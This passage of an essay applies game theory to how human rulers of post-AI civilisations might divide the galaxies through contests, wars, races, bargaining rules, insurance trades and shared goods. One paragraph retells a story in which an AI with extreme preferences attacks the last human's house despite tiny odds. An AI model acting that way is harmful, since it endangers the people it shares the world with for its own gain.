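The size of the prize does not affect these percentages. Two linear rulers would spend five galaxies each competing for 20, or five billion each competing for 20 billion. Corchón points out that a contestant's chance of winning can also stand for the fraction of the prize they receive, so the same arithmetic covers rivals who spend heavily and end up sharing.

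Neither ruler can do better by changing only its own spending. If A cut its spending from five billion galaxies to four billion while B stayed at five billion, A's chance of winning would drop to 44%, and its average gain would fall from 5 billion galaxies to 4.89 billion. If A instead raised its spending to six billion, its average gain would fall to 4.91 billion. Both rulers would prefer that neither spent anything, but if B spent nothing, A could win the whole prize by spending very little.

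How much they burn depends on how strongly spending affects the result. Corchón also gives a version in which a ruler's chance is proportional to its spending, *G*, raised to a power *ε* between 0 and 1. A lower *ε* means outspending a rival helps less. The share burnt is then *ε*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *ε* at 0.1, two rulers burn 5% of the prize instead of half, however large the prize is.

Gordon Tullock's simple model of contests predicts that two contestants will together spend 50% of the prize, but in laboratory experiments they have spent about 56% on average. In real lobbying, companies seem to spend far less than the model implies. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, and risk aversion is one proposed explanation. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, showed that the share spent by risk-averse contestants approaches the risk-neutral share as the prize becomes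 small. For larger prizes the two shares can differ, so rulers with diminishing returns may spend a different share of the prize when competing for one galaxy than for a billion.

A ruler already past a ceiling spends nothing on winning more. The prize is worth zero to them, so their expected gain is minus whatever they spend (−*G*<sub>i</sub>), which is highest when they spend nothing. A ruler who still values the prize may also drop out. With three rulers, Corchón's conditions imply that one who values the prize less than half as much as the other two do will stay out, because the others are spending so much that even a small chance of winning would require more spending than it is worth. But this covers only contests for new territory. If the prize includes the galaxies a satisfied ruler already holds, that ruler has a reason to spend on defence.

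The formula also assumes that rulers have enough resources to spend the amount it gives. Suppose two linear rulers hold one galaxy each and compete for the other 20 billion. Each would like to spend five billion galaxies but has only one galaxy, so each stakes everything. Together they burn two galaxies, a ten-billionth of the prize. Limited holdings therefore keep the waste small when the whole prize is decided at once. If the prize arrives in batches, rulers can spend their earlier winnings on later contests. For example, if each batch were four times what one ruler then held, and the rulers treated every batch as a separate contest, both would stake everything each time and together burn half of every batch.

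### Why both sides would still prefer a deal

Since fighting wastes part of what the rulers are fighting over, they should be able to find a division that leaves both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the failure to find one as the central puzzle about war. He imagines two people dividing $100, either of whom can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. With even odds, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

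Suppose rulers A and B both value galaxies linearly and could fight over a stock of them. A would win with probability *p*, the winner would take the whole stock, and each side would suffer losses equal to a fraction *c* of it. War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*. The width of this bargaining range is 2*c*, so it depends on the losses from war relative to the stock.

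The next table applies this to evenly matched rulers. Its last row uses the earlier winner-take-nearly-all contest, which a ruler with logarithmic utility values as much as a guaranteed 141,000 galaxies.

| Rulers | Cost of war to each | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% of the stock | 40% to 60% |
| Linear | 0.1% of the stock | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| Linear | 1 galaxy out of 20 billion | within 0.000000005 percentage points of 50% |
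| Logarithmic | nothing | 0.0007% to 99.9993% |

If war uses up a fixed amount of resources while the stock grows, linear rulers' bargaining range shrinks towards zero as a share of the stock. It never vanishes, because an equal split still leaves each ruler a galaxy better off than they could expect to be after a war, but there is almost no room for error. Logarithmic rulers have a huge range even when war uses up nothing, because they dislike the gamble itself. Fearon likewise finds that risk aversion widens the range.

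A narrow range of possible deals matters when rulers disagree about who would win. Each will reject any deal worth less than what they expect to get from war, so a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 100% plus the combined share of the stock they would lose by fighting. If each side would lose 10% of the stock, two rulers who each expect a 55% chance of winning can still agree. If each would lose only one galaxy, the estimates must add up to less than 100.00000001%, so even slight overconfidence on both sides rules out a deal.

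The losses from war might not stay fixed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, argues that an advanced civilisation could convert its own matter into energy and disperse it rather than let an invader have it. If the losing side could destroy half of the whole stock, a war that either side was equally likely to win would be worth only a quarter of the original stock to each linear ruler, and both would prefer any split between 25% and 75% to fighting. The spending in the contest model gives the same range, because each of two rulers uses up a quarter of the prize. However, that spending widens the range only if the rulers have not yet made it, because once both have built their fleets, those resources are gone whether they fight or not.

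Rulers with linear wants therefore always value another galaxy, but such wants do not by themselves cause war. Two linear rulers who know the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal would always prefer some division to a costly fight. Wants with increasing returns come closer to causing war on their own. If each ruler, like the earlier collector, values a share of the stock by its square, an even chance of everything is worth as much as a guaranteed 71%, which they cannot both have. But they could still draw lots rather than fight. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) also finds that a bargaining range exists even when the thing in dispute cannot be divided. However, the loser of a lottery may refuse to hand over the prize.

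### How deals break down

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. One is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight, and can get better terms by exaggerating both. If A announces an unbeatable new weapon, B cannot tell whether A is bluffing, because a ruler without the weapon would gain by making the same announcement. B may then refuse terms it would have accepted with full information. When war would consume only a small share of the stock, even a small mistake of this kind can prevent a deal between linear rulers.

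The other reason is that a ruler may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose two linear rulers are evenly matched today, but A's AI systems are improving faster and will give A a 90% chance of winning a war next year. Each side would lose 5% of the stock by fighting. If B fights now, B can expect 50% − 5% = 45%. If B waits, A can expect 90% − 5% = 85% from fighting, so A will not honour any deal that leaves B with more than 15%. Even if A sincerely offers B half today, B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise next year. B therefore fights now, although both would prefer an equal split that lasted.

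Powell traces several kinds of conflict to this problem and finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Concessions can make the problem worse, since the resources a ruler hands over to keep the peace may help a rival arm itself and demand more.

Rulers with linear wants lose more from such a failure. In the example, B loses at least 30% of the stock by waiting, which is six billion of the 20 billion galaxies. If B wanted at most 100 galaxies, the 5% share that A would have to offer would still be a billion galaxies, and B would have no reason to fight over the rest.

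### Racing for unclaimed galaxies

Rulers who never attack one another could still compete for territory that nobody owns. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonisation in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Each colony grows for a while and then turns its resources into "seeds", craft that found new colonies. Colonies that put everything into fast, durable seeds get ahead of those that use their resources to live well, so after enough generations the colonists at the frontier are the ones who care most about staying there.

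Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more survived, some colony could give up part of its growth for extra speed and pull ahead. A frontier colony that turned its star system into a million seeds would therefore produce, on average, one new colony. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences do not build lasting civilisations either, because they are in a hurry to catch up.

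A small group of rulers might not behave like this. Hanson assumes many independent colonies with varied or changing values, and enough time for selection to work on them. Rulers whose AI systems obeyed them might suppress that variety, and a small group could more easily agree on rules against racing. Hanson (2008) later wrote that frontier behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

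But two rulers could start a race even without evolution. A lone ruler loses very little by waiting, but a ruler with a rival could lose every galaxy the rival reaches first. Over a billion light years, a craft travelling near the speed of light arrives about a year earlier if it goes faster by just a billionth of that speed. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, even that lead is worth spending resources on.

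Sandberg calculates the resources needed to send craft directly to distant galaxies at different speeds. Direct travel leaves fewer generations for Hanson's selection to act on. A craft that must brake with its own ideal rocket needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload if it travels at 87% of the speed of light, and about 20 times its payload at 99.5%. When launch energy is included, the faster craft uses about 27 times the resources per kilogram delivered but travels only 15% faster. Dust and radiation also limit speed in practice.

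In Sandberg's model, if two groups start together and can observe each other, the richer one wins every target by matching the other's craft and using its extra resources to make its own faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster craft, but the richer group could copy that too. Secrecy gives the poorer group a better chance, and a reason to launch early, before anyone notices.

Still, Sandberg doubts that speed alone would waste much of the universe. By his estimate, the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of craft towards each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light. The number of craft could cause bigger losses. Once both rulers have reached the speed limit, each can improve the odds only by sending more craft, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets.

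The race then resembles the contest model, because a ruler's chance of arriving first is roughly their share of the craft sent. Suppose two linear rulers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If each uses a quarter of a galaxy's resources to build craft, each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy on average. If they had agreed to share the second galaxy, each would have had a whole one.

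Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also warns that a free-for-all could waste resources on ever more and faster probes, but says it is unclear how much would be lost. The loss depends on how quickly anyone could harvest a star. If that took billions of years, the frontier would have moved on before most of the energy was available to spend on the race. If colonists could harvest stars quickly but travel only short distances at a time, each new colony would have the energy and the nearby targets to keep racing.

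This waste could happen without any battles, even under defence dominance, where holding a territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Secure ownership makes the first claim more valuable, because the winner can expect to keep the galaxy.

### Fear or appetite?

An objection to all these models is that rulers might fight because they fear being eliminated rather than because they want more galaxies. Even a ruler with enough galaxies would have reason to fear a rival who could disable their AI systems in an afternoon.

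Suppose two rulers want only to survive. Whoever attacks first wins 90% of the time, and the loser dies. Ruler A has a 90% chance of surviving by attacking and a 1 − 0.9*b* chance by waiting, where *b* is the probability that B attacks. Attacking is therefore safer if A thinks *b* is above about 11%. B can make the same calculation, and knowing that A might attack out of fear gives B a reason to attack too. Adding more galaxies would not change this calculation. If the first attacker won only 10% of the time, waiting would be safer however likely B was to attack.

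Fearon would add that fear alone does not explain why frightened rulers fail to make a deal. In this example, both would gladly agree not to attack, but each would be safer breaking the agreement if they suspected that the other might. Powell treats first-strike advantages as another case in which the parties cannot make their promises believable. Fear can therefore lead to war between rulers who are completely satisfied with what they have, if a surprise attack is likely to succeed or the balance of power is changing quickly.

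Drexler writes that war began as a struggle for resources but has since acquired other causes, including religion, grievances and threats to security, whose effects would persist even if competition for resources disappeared. He also regards the desire for power over others as a continuing problem, since more resources do not remove it as easily as they relieve poverty. To address fear, he proposes that defences can be made stable even when one party has much more than another, so that its wealth need not threaten anyone else. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts this without working it out, although the optimistic argument depends on it as much as on diminishing returns.

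Writers disagree about how safe anyone would be in space. Torres, writing in Nautilus, uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising the universe could make human extinction more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects this picture of endless insecurity as "largely flawed". The danger to rulers depends largely on whether an attack can succeed across the distance between them. Sandberg assumes that an attack would not be worthwhile, because the defender can destroy whatever the attacker came for. But he makes an exception for attackers with goals other than resources, which would cover a ruler who attacks out of fear to eliminate a rival.

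While the rulers share one solar system, fear probably explains conflict better than the desire for more resources does. Their AI systems and factories would be close together, a technical lead could grow quickly, and one successful strike might decide the whole conflict. The desire for more would matter more once each ruler held distant territory that the others couldn't conquer, because a ruler who valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would still race for unclaimed ones even when secure, unlike a ruler whose wants level off. Evidence that rulers' wants level off is therefore more reassuring about the distant future than about the first years of joint rule.

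Either motive can produce the other. A ruler content with 100 galaxies might seek thousands more to build defences against a neighbour with linear preferences. The neighbour would see only a rival that kept expanding. With reliable defences, the first ruler would stop seeking more territory, but the neighbour would still want every remaining galaxy.

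## What happens when one ruler is easily satisfied and another is not?

Two rulers might share the universe with almost no loss to either if one is much more easily satisfied than the other. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, most people have common-sense values and would regard a flourishing Milky Way as close to the best possible future. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it is. If the first group fills the Milky Way with its ideal society and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they could want, with the utilitarians giving up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

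The same division would suit a ruler who wants only the Milky Way and a ruler with linear preferences who doesn't care where their galaxies are. The linear ruler would need some matter from the Milky Way to start expanding, but Sandberg estimates that one solar system is enough to send craft to every reachable star.

However, the example doesn't show why the rulers would settle on these terms. The linear ruler could demand part of the Milky Way as well, and the contented ruler could demand half the universe and ask for something in return for giving it up.

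### Two rules for dividing a stock

The best-known theory of such bargains comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Every possible deal gives each ruler some gain in utility over that point, and the Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, list the four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

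- No other deal would be better for both rulers.
- Rulers in identical positions get equal utility.
- Changing the units of a ruler's utility function doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the rulers would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

Let the stock be 1, and suppose that both rulers get nothing if they fail to agree. Ruler A is linear. If B receives a share *y*, worth *u*(*y*) to B, the Nash solution maximises

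(1 − *y*) × *u*(*y*).

If B is also linear, the product is (1 − *y*)*y*, which is largest when each has half.

Now suppose that B's utility is *y* up to a hard ceiling at 0.001, or 20 million galaxies. Below the ceiling, each extra galaxy raises B's gain by a much larger percentage than it lowers A's, so the product of their gains keeps rising. Above the ceiling, giving B more only reduces A's gain. A therefore gives up exactly 0.001 of the stock, which fully satisfies B.

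A gives up far more when B has diminishing returns but no ceiling. If B's utility is ln(1 + *y*/0.001), the product is largest when *y* is about 0.163, so B gets 16% of the stock, or 3.3 billion galaxies. A share of 0.001 would give B only a tenth of the utility of owning everything.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives another rule from different conditions. The rule gives each ruler the same fraction of the most that ruler could gain from any acceptable deal. If B has the hard ceiling, B receives 1/1,001 of the stock, and both rulers get 99.9% of their maximum. If B has the logarithmic utility, B receives 22% of the stock, and both get 78% of their maximum.

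The next table varies the point at which the logarithmic ruler's returns begin to diminish noticeably. The 0.001 in the formula corresponds to 20 million galaxies.

| Where B's returns begin to diminish | B's share under Nash | B's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion galaxies | 34% | 36% |
| 20 million galaxies | 16% | 22% |
| 20,000 galaxies | 8% | 14% |
| 1 galaxy | 5% | 10% |

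Even a ruler whose returns diminish from the first galaxy receives more than 900 million galaxies under Nash's rule. The deal over the Milky Way therefore requires almost no sacrifice only if the ruler's preferences have a ceiling, or something very close to one, and not just diminishing returns.

The rules also treat unused options differently. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's fourth condition with a requirement that a ruler never lose when that ruler's options improve. Suppose the rulers agree that nobody may own more than 90% of the stock. Under Nash's rule, A would get 84% without the cap, so the cap changes nothing. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A would get 78% without the cap, but the cap lowers the most A could hope to get, and B's share rises from 22% to 26%. A ruler who expected to bargain under this rule would therefore have reason to oppose even a cap set above the share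 that ruler would get.

### Why caution can be costly

Under both rules the logarithmic ruler gets less than half, and the usual explanation is that it is less willing to risk the talks failing. Suppose the rulers are about to agree on equal halves, and each considers holding out for one more percentage point. For that extra point, a linear ruler would accept a 2% chance of ending up with nothing. The logarithmic ruler in the worked example would accept only a 0.3% chance, because so much of its utility comes from the share it already expects. The linear ruler can therefore push harder. When the logarithmic ruler's share has fallen to 16%, both would accept a risk of just over 1% for another point, so neither can push harder.

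Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this. When rulers bargain over riskless outcomes, the more risk-averse a ruler is, the less they receive. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

The theorem gives some rulers a reason to lie about their preferences. A logarithmic ruler that convinced A it was linear would receive half of the stock instead of 16%. A ruler with a ceiling at 20 million galaxies already gets all 20 million, so it has no reason to exaggerate unless it wants spare galaxies for defence.

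But the theorem is less robust than it looks. Rausser and Simon show that the risks that matter are those that include a breakdown of talks or a similarly bad result, so a ruler can be cautious about other gambles and still bargain hard. For example, a ruler whose utility is linear up to half of the stock and flat above it values an even chance of 40% or 60% of the stock as much as a guaranteed 45%, while the logarithmic ruler values it as much as a guaranteed 49%. The ruler with the ceiling is more cautious about this gamble, yet Nash's rule gives it half of the stock against a linear rival, because it is hard to satisfy at the low end, where the threat of getting nothing matters most.

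Volij and Winter question why attitudes to risk should affect the final division, which contains no risk, when Nash's model doesn't include the chance that talks will fail. In ordinary expected utility theory, a curved utility function represents both a ruler's caution and the falling value of extra galaxies, so the theorem can't separate them. Volij and Winter redo the analysis using economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which the value of extra resources stays constant and caution is represented separately. Two risk-averse parties then get the same Nash division however cautious they are.

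Models that describe the haggling move by move also give mixed results. Osborne studied one in which each party is unsure about the other, and found that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* examines bargainers who take turns making offers and lose value with each delay, and finds that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even if neither side has private information. The percentages above are therefore best read as results of two particular rules, and as weak predictions of what actual rulers would agree to.

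### What happens without a deal

So far, we have assumed that both rulers get nothing if they disagree. Suppose instead that disagreement leads to a war that destroys nothing and gives the winner the whole stock. The table shows how much B then receives under Nash's rule when A's utility is linear.

| B's chance of winning a war | B has a ceiling at 0.1% of the stock | B is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
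| 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 69% |

Military strength hardly affects the division if B is satisfied with a small share. Even if B would almost certainly win a war, B has no use for 99.9% of the resources and can let A have them in return for a guaranteed 0.1%. For the logarithmic ruler, strength matters more than any other factor in the calculation.

Secure ownership can remove the reason for a deal. If a linear ruler and a logarithmic ruler each already held half of the galaxies and neither could attack, the logarithmic ruler would keep its half, because any transfer would leave one of them worse off. A ruler with a ceiling in the same position could hand over nearly all of its half without being worse off, but it would want none of the linear ruler's galaxies in return.

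MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the timing of a bargain can change its outcome. Suppose the earlier ruler, whose linear want takes over at a billion galaxies, bargains with a purely linear one, and each would keep a single galaxy if they disagreed. Nash's rule gives the first ruler about 920 million galaxies, less than 5% of the stock. If they begin talks only after each has secured a billion, the first ruler has met its more urgent wants and values every further galaxy equally, so the rule gives each of them ten billion. The linear ruler would therefore want to settle early, and the other would gain by waiting if it could be sure of reaching its first billion.

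### The slug and the galaxy

Some bargaining rules try to take power into account. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, imagines a galaxy-spanning republic meeting a slug that owns at most one leaf. A rule that gave their preferences equal weight would give the slug a large part of the galaxy's production. Armstrong proposes measuring each party's utility on a scale where 0 is what it gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all of the other's decisions. The parties then choose the outcome with the highest combined score.

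The republic could gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, so one leaf is worth a full point to the republic. The slug could gain a galaxy, so giving the slug a full point would take a galaxy's resources. The sum of their points is highest when the republic gets almost everything it wants. Armstrong considers this a sensible reflection of their relative power.

The rule gives results close to the others when it divides the shared stock and each ruler gets nothing by default. The ruler with a ceiling gets 0.1%, and the logarithmic ruler gets 14%. The rule fails badly when both parties already own something, as Wei Dai showed with a counterexample in a comment on the post. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear in the resource. Bob values the first unit at 1, the next 0.9 units at 0.1 in total, and anything further at nothing.

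Bob could therefore gain at most 0.1 by controlling Alice, and the rule multiplies his utilities by ten so that this gain counts as a full point. Moving 0.9 units from Alice to Bob now adds 1 to the total for Bob and subtracts only 0.9 for Alice. Bob ends up with 1.9 of the two units, although he barely wants the extra 0.9, and Alice loses nine-tenths of what she owned. Another commenter replied that the real cause is the heavy weight the rule gives to anyone whose best possible outcome is only slightly better than the default. Diminishing returns are one reason someone might have so little to gain.

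The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would leave Alice and Bob with one unit each, because neither allows a deal that makes someone worse off than no deal. Armstrong's rule gives a different result because it adds the two scores, so a large enough gain for one party can outweigh a loss for the other. Nash's rule multiplies the gains, so the product is zero if either party gains nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises the scores that Armstrong's rule adds.

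Armstrong accepts that deals under his rule can leave someone worse off, and he allows for a version that excludes such deals. But he argues that a party who doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to gain more from them than it loses. That argument doesn't apply to a few rulers who know one another well. In Wei Dai's second example, two linear rulers own 10.1 billion and 9.9 billion galaxies, and the rule gives everything to the richer one. Armstrong replied that any rule that adds utilities tends to pick an extreme when both parties are linear, but this gives the poorer ruler little reason to accept the rule.

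### Selling insurance

Rulers whose preferences differ in this way can also gain by trading risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which the total stock will turn out to be either 200 units or 20, with equal probability, and Annie and Bob will each own half. Annie's utility is linear in resources and Bob's is logarithmic. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the stock is large and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is small.

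| | Large world | Small world |
|---|---|---|
| Each without a deal | 100 | 10 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 |

Annie's average holding rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Both prefer the deal, in which Annie in effect sells Bob insurance against a small world.

The trade works because an extra unit is worth ten times as much to Bob when he has 10 units as when he has 100, but worth the same to Annie in either case. For a small trade starting from equal holdings, Bob would give up as many as ten units in the large world for each extra unit in the small one, and Annie would accept anything above one. In the example he gives up 3.75 for each extra unit. They could go further. If Annie gave up all 10 of her units in the small world, Bob would have all 20 there and would accept as few as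 50 of the 200 in the large one.

Rulers could make such a deal over the uncertainty about dark energy, since the number of reachable galaxies depends on how the expansion of space continues. The linear ruler would take a larger share of a large universe, and the cautious ruler would take most of a small one. They would have to agree before anyone knew the answer, like the agreements rulers might make before knowing who will win a contest. Once the answer was known, one of them would be giving up resources and getting nothing in return. The linear ruler in particular might owe almost everything it had if the universe turned out to be small.

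MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another risk that even very advanced technology may not remove, that other civilisations have already settled some distant galaxies. A linear ruler could take the galaxies that might be occupied and leave the certainly empty ones to a cautious ruler. But if each galaxy's chance of being occupied were independent, anyone with a claim to a billion galaxies would face almost no risk, because the number of empty ones would be close to the expected number. Insurance would be valuable mainly against a risk that affects all the galaxies at once, such as a single civilisation having claimed the whole region.

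Caution can also become an advantage when a deal involves risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, confirm that caution is a disadvantage when outcomes are riskless. But they find that when a deal might leave someone worse off than no deal, a more cautious party must receive better terms to accept it. If a joint venture had a 10% chance of destroying nine-tenths of each ruler's holdings, a linear ruler would join only if success increased its holdings by more than 10%, and a logarithmic ruler only if the increase were more than 29%.

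### Rulers who would rather flip a coin

Two rulers with increasing returns, like the earlier collectors who valued a share by its square, would both rather flip a coin for the whole stock than split it equally. Volij and Winter point out that Nash's rule selects the same lottery for any two risk-loving parties, however much they like risk. A linear ruler could also agree to a coin flip with one of them, since it is indifferent between the flip and an equal split.

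The logarithmic ruler would not agree to a gamble, and would have to accept a smaller share to avoid one. In the first bargaining example, where disagreement leaves both with nothing, replacing the linear ruler with one who values a share in proportion to its square cuts the logarithmic ruler's share from 16% to about 10%.

Rulers with increasing returns will sometimes trade what they have for a small chance of getting everything. A ruler who owns 10% of the stock, and whose utility is the square of their share, gets a utility of 0.01, the same as from a 1% chance of everything. A linear ruler who owns the other 90% could offer a 2% chance of everything in exchange for that 10%. The trade would double the first ruler's expected utility and raise the linear ruler's expected share from 90% to 98%. A logarithmic ruler in the linear ruler's position would never make the offer if losing meant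 keeping only a single galaxy.

The two rulers can also trade insurance. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, mako yass (2024) describes two friends who will either both have 10 gold pieces or both have 40. Amicus has diminishing returns and Vespasian has increasing returns, so Vespasian promises to give Amicus some gold if they are poor, and Amicus promises to give the same amount back if they are rich. Suppose the odds are even, the amount is 5, and Amicus values gold by its square root and Vespasian by its square. The trade raises Amicus's expected utility from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

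Extreme versions of these preferences would make even the Milky Way deal unsafe. Suppose a ruler's utility doubles with every galaxy, and it owns all of them except ours. Taking the last one would double its utility again, so an attack would be worthwhile whenever it had a better than even chance of success, even if failure meant losing everything. In another of yass's stories, an AI with such preferences owns nearly the whole world and attacks the last human's house with a one in 80 billion chance of success, although the human can destroy the accessible universe in reply. A commenter suggests that the human should instead have offered the AI a lottery with slightly better odds of winning the house. The AI would have to give up the world if it lost, so this would work only if it could be trusted to do that.

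It is unclear how common such preferences would be. Yass argues that diminishing returns arise naturally, because anyone with several projects does the best ones first, but is unsure whether the same will hold for AI systems. A commenter adds that such gamblers tend to eliminate themselves, since someone who stakes everything on 20 even bets in a row has about one chance in a million of surviving. But a handful of rulers would have few bets to survive. If five equally endowed rulers drew lots for all the resources, the winner would have survived a single gamble at one in five odds and would have nobody left to gamble against.

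## Can rulers who all want everything still gain from one another?

Dividing a fixed stock of identical galaxies is zero-sum for two rulers whose utility is linear in the number they hold. But both might gain from dealing with each other if the galaxies differ, if one ruler is better at using them, or if the rulers have some wants in common.

### Trading places, products and predictions

Suppose there are 10 billion near galaxies and 10 billion distant ones, and two rulers each have half of each kind. Ruler A is impatient and values a near galaxy twice as much as a distant one. Ruler B values them equally. If A trades five billion distant galaxies for four billion of B's near ones, A's utility rises from 15 billion to 18 billion and B's from 10 billion to 11 billion, even though both have linear preferences.

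Such trades could continue even at technological maturity, when no better technology is left to discover. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that groups would still differ in which resources they want, where, and how soon. One might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. But once each galaxy belongs to the ruler who values it most relative to other galaxies, no such trades remain. Patient rulers who don't care where their galaxies are have no trades of this kind to make.

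Rulers can also gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. Say that in one year A's factories can build ten probes or ten solar collectors, while B's can build two probes or six collectors. A is better at both, but A gives up only one collector for each probe it builds, while B gives up three. If B builds six collectors and trades four of them to A for two probes, B ends up with two probes and two collectors. If B had built the two probes itself, it would have had no collectors. A gives up two collectors to build the probes and gets four in return. This gain would probably shrink as technology matured, because rulers with the best possible factories would be about equally good at everything.

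Rulers who disagree about the future can bet on it. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that dark energy is constant and B thinks there is a 30% chance, each expects to gain 0.4 galaxies for every galaxy staked at even odds. Both want to make the bet, even though it creates no galaxies and only one of them will win. Since their expected gains grow in proportion to the stake, two linear rulers would want to bet everything, and the loser would be left with nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent advice would make such disagreements less common.

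### Sharing costs

Almost any ruler can use accurate knowledge, whatever they want to do with their galaxies. Suppose a research programme uses up a billion galaxies and makes every remaining galaxy 20% more productive. Two rulers with 10 billion galaxies each would gain even from running it separately, and each would end up with the equivalent of 10.8 billion. If they each contributed half the galaxies and shared the results, each would have the equivalent of 11.4 billion. Cooperation matters even more for ten rulers with two billion each. A ruler who ran the programme alone would end up with the equivalent of only 1.2 billion, so nobody would do it, but together they could each have 2.28 billion.

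Most of the gain from sharing knowledge disappears once the rulers have learned everything useful, though some knowledge may still take a lot of resources to acquire. For example, they might want to run vast simulations of how history could have gone and share the results. While there are still useful things to learn, a ruler might refuse to share a discovery that could help a rival build weapons.

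The benefits of shared security could last longer. Every ruler would gain from defending against hostile aliens and preventing vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything it reaches. Technological maturity might not remove these dangers. But if protecting the whole stock took only 0.1% of it, two rulers who split that amount equally would each save just 0.05% of the stock compared with protecting it alone.

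### One galaxy for two purposes

Two rulers can sometimes get what they want from the same galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The groups could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise instead of dividing the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of compromise a hybrid good. If it gave each of two equal rulers 80% of what they could get by using all the resources in their own way, both would prefer it to half of the resources.

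The compromise doesn't have to suit both rulers equally well. Suppose A wants monuments and B wants happy digital minds. Computers built as monuments are as good to A as any other monuments, but run only 40% as many minds as ordinary computers. If the rulers filled two-thirds of the galaxies with these monuments and B filled the rest with ordinary computers, A would get 67% of the most A could get from all the galaxies, and B would get 60%. Two linear rulers can gain from a hybrid good whenever the percentages it gives them add up to more than 100, because dividing the galaxies without it always gives percentages that add up to exactly 100.

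The possible gain is limited, however. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even an ideal compromise can only double what two equal owners get, since each already has half. A hundredfold gain would require something almost ideal by 100 different standards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many good compromises exist between people with linear preferences. Each person wants whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, which is probably something very specific. For example, the arrangement of matter that produces the most bliss might produce no wisdom. If every compromise gave each of two rulers only 30% of what they wanted, they would do better to split the galaxies and each use their share as they liked.

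Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. In another of their examples, two people care about religious worship but follow different gods, while a third cares mostly about the environment. A society could worship one god and protect its forests, but neither believer would accept worship of both gods. Each believer may therefore have more to trade with the environmentalist than with the other believer. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences". The same problem could affect a ruling clique from one party, army or company if its members agreed about what mattered most but disagreed about the details.

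### Pooling resources for a shared value

Similar rulers have a better chance of valuing some of the same things. A moral public good is a use of resources that several parties value whoever pays for it, such as preventing suffering or creating flourishing civilisations. Suppose a ruler's utility is

*x* + *m* × *y*,

where *x* is the ruler's spending on private wants and *y* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The number *m* is how much the ruler values a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of private spending.

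If *m* is below 1, no ruler will fund the shared good alone, because moving one galaxy to it reduces the ruler's private utility by 1 and adds only *m*. But if *n* equal rulers each move one galaxy, each still gives up 1 and now gains *nm*, because all *n* galaxies go to the shared good. Everyone gains if *nm* is greater than 1, that is, if *m* is greater than 1/*n*. Since preferences are linear, a deal worth making for one galaxy each is worth making for all their galaxies.

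Forethought gives an example with a million people who each own a galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If they all act alone, they make simulations and each get a utility of 1. If they all fund the shared good, they each get 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

The next table repeats the calculation for small groups of rulers. It shows each ruler's utility from pooling everything as a multiple of their utility from spending privately.

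| Equal owners | *m* must be above | If *m* = 0.001 | If *m* = 0.2 | If *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

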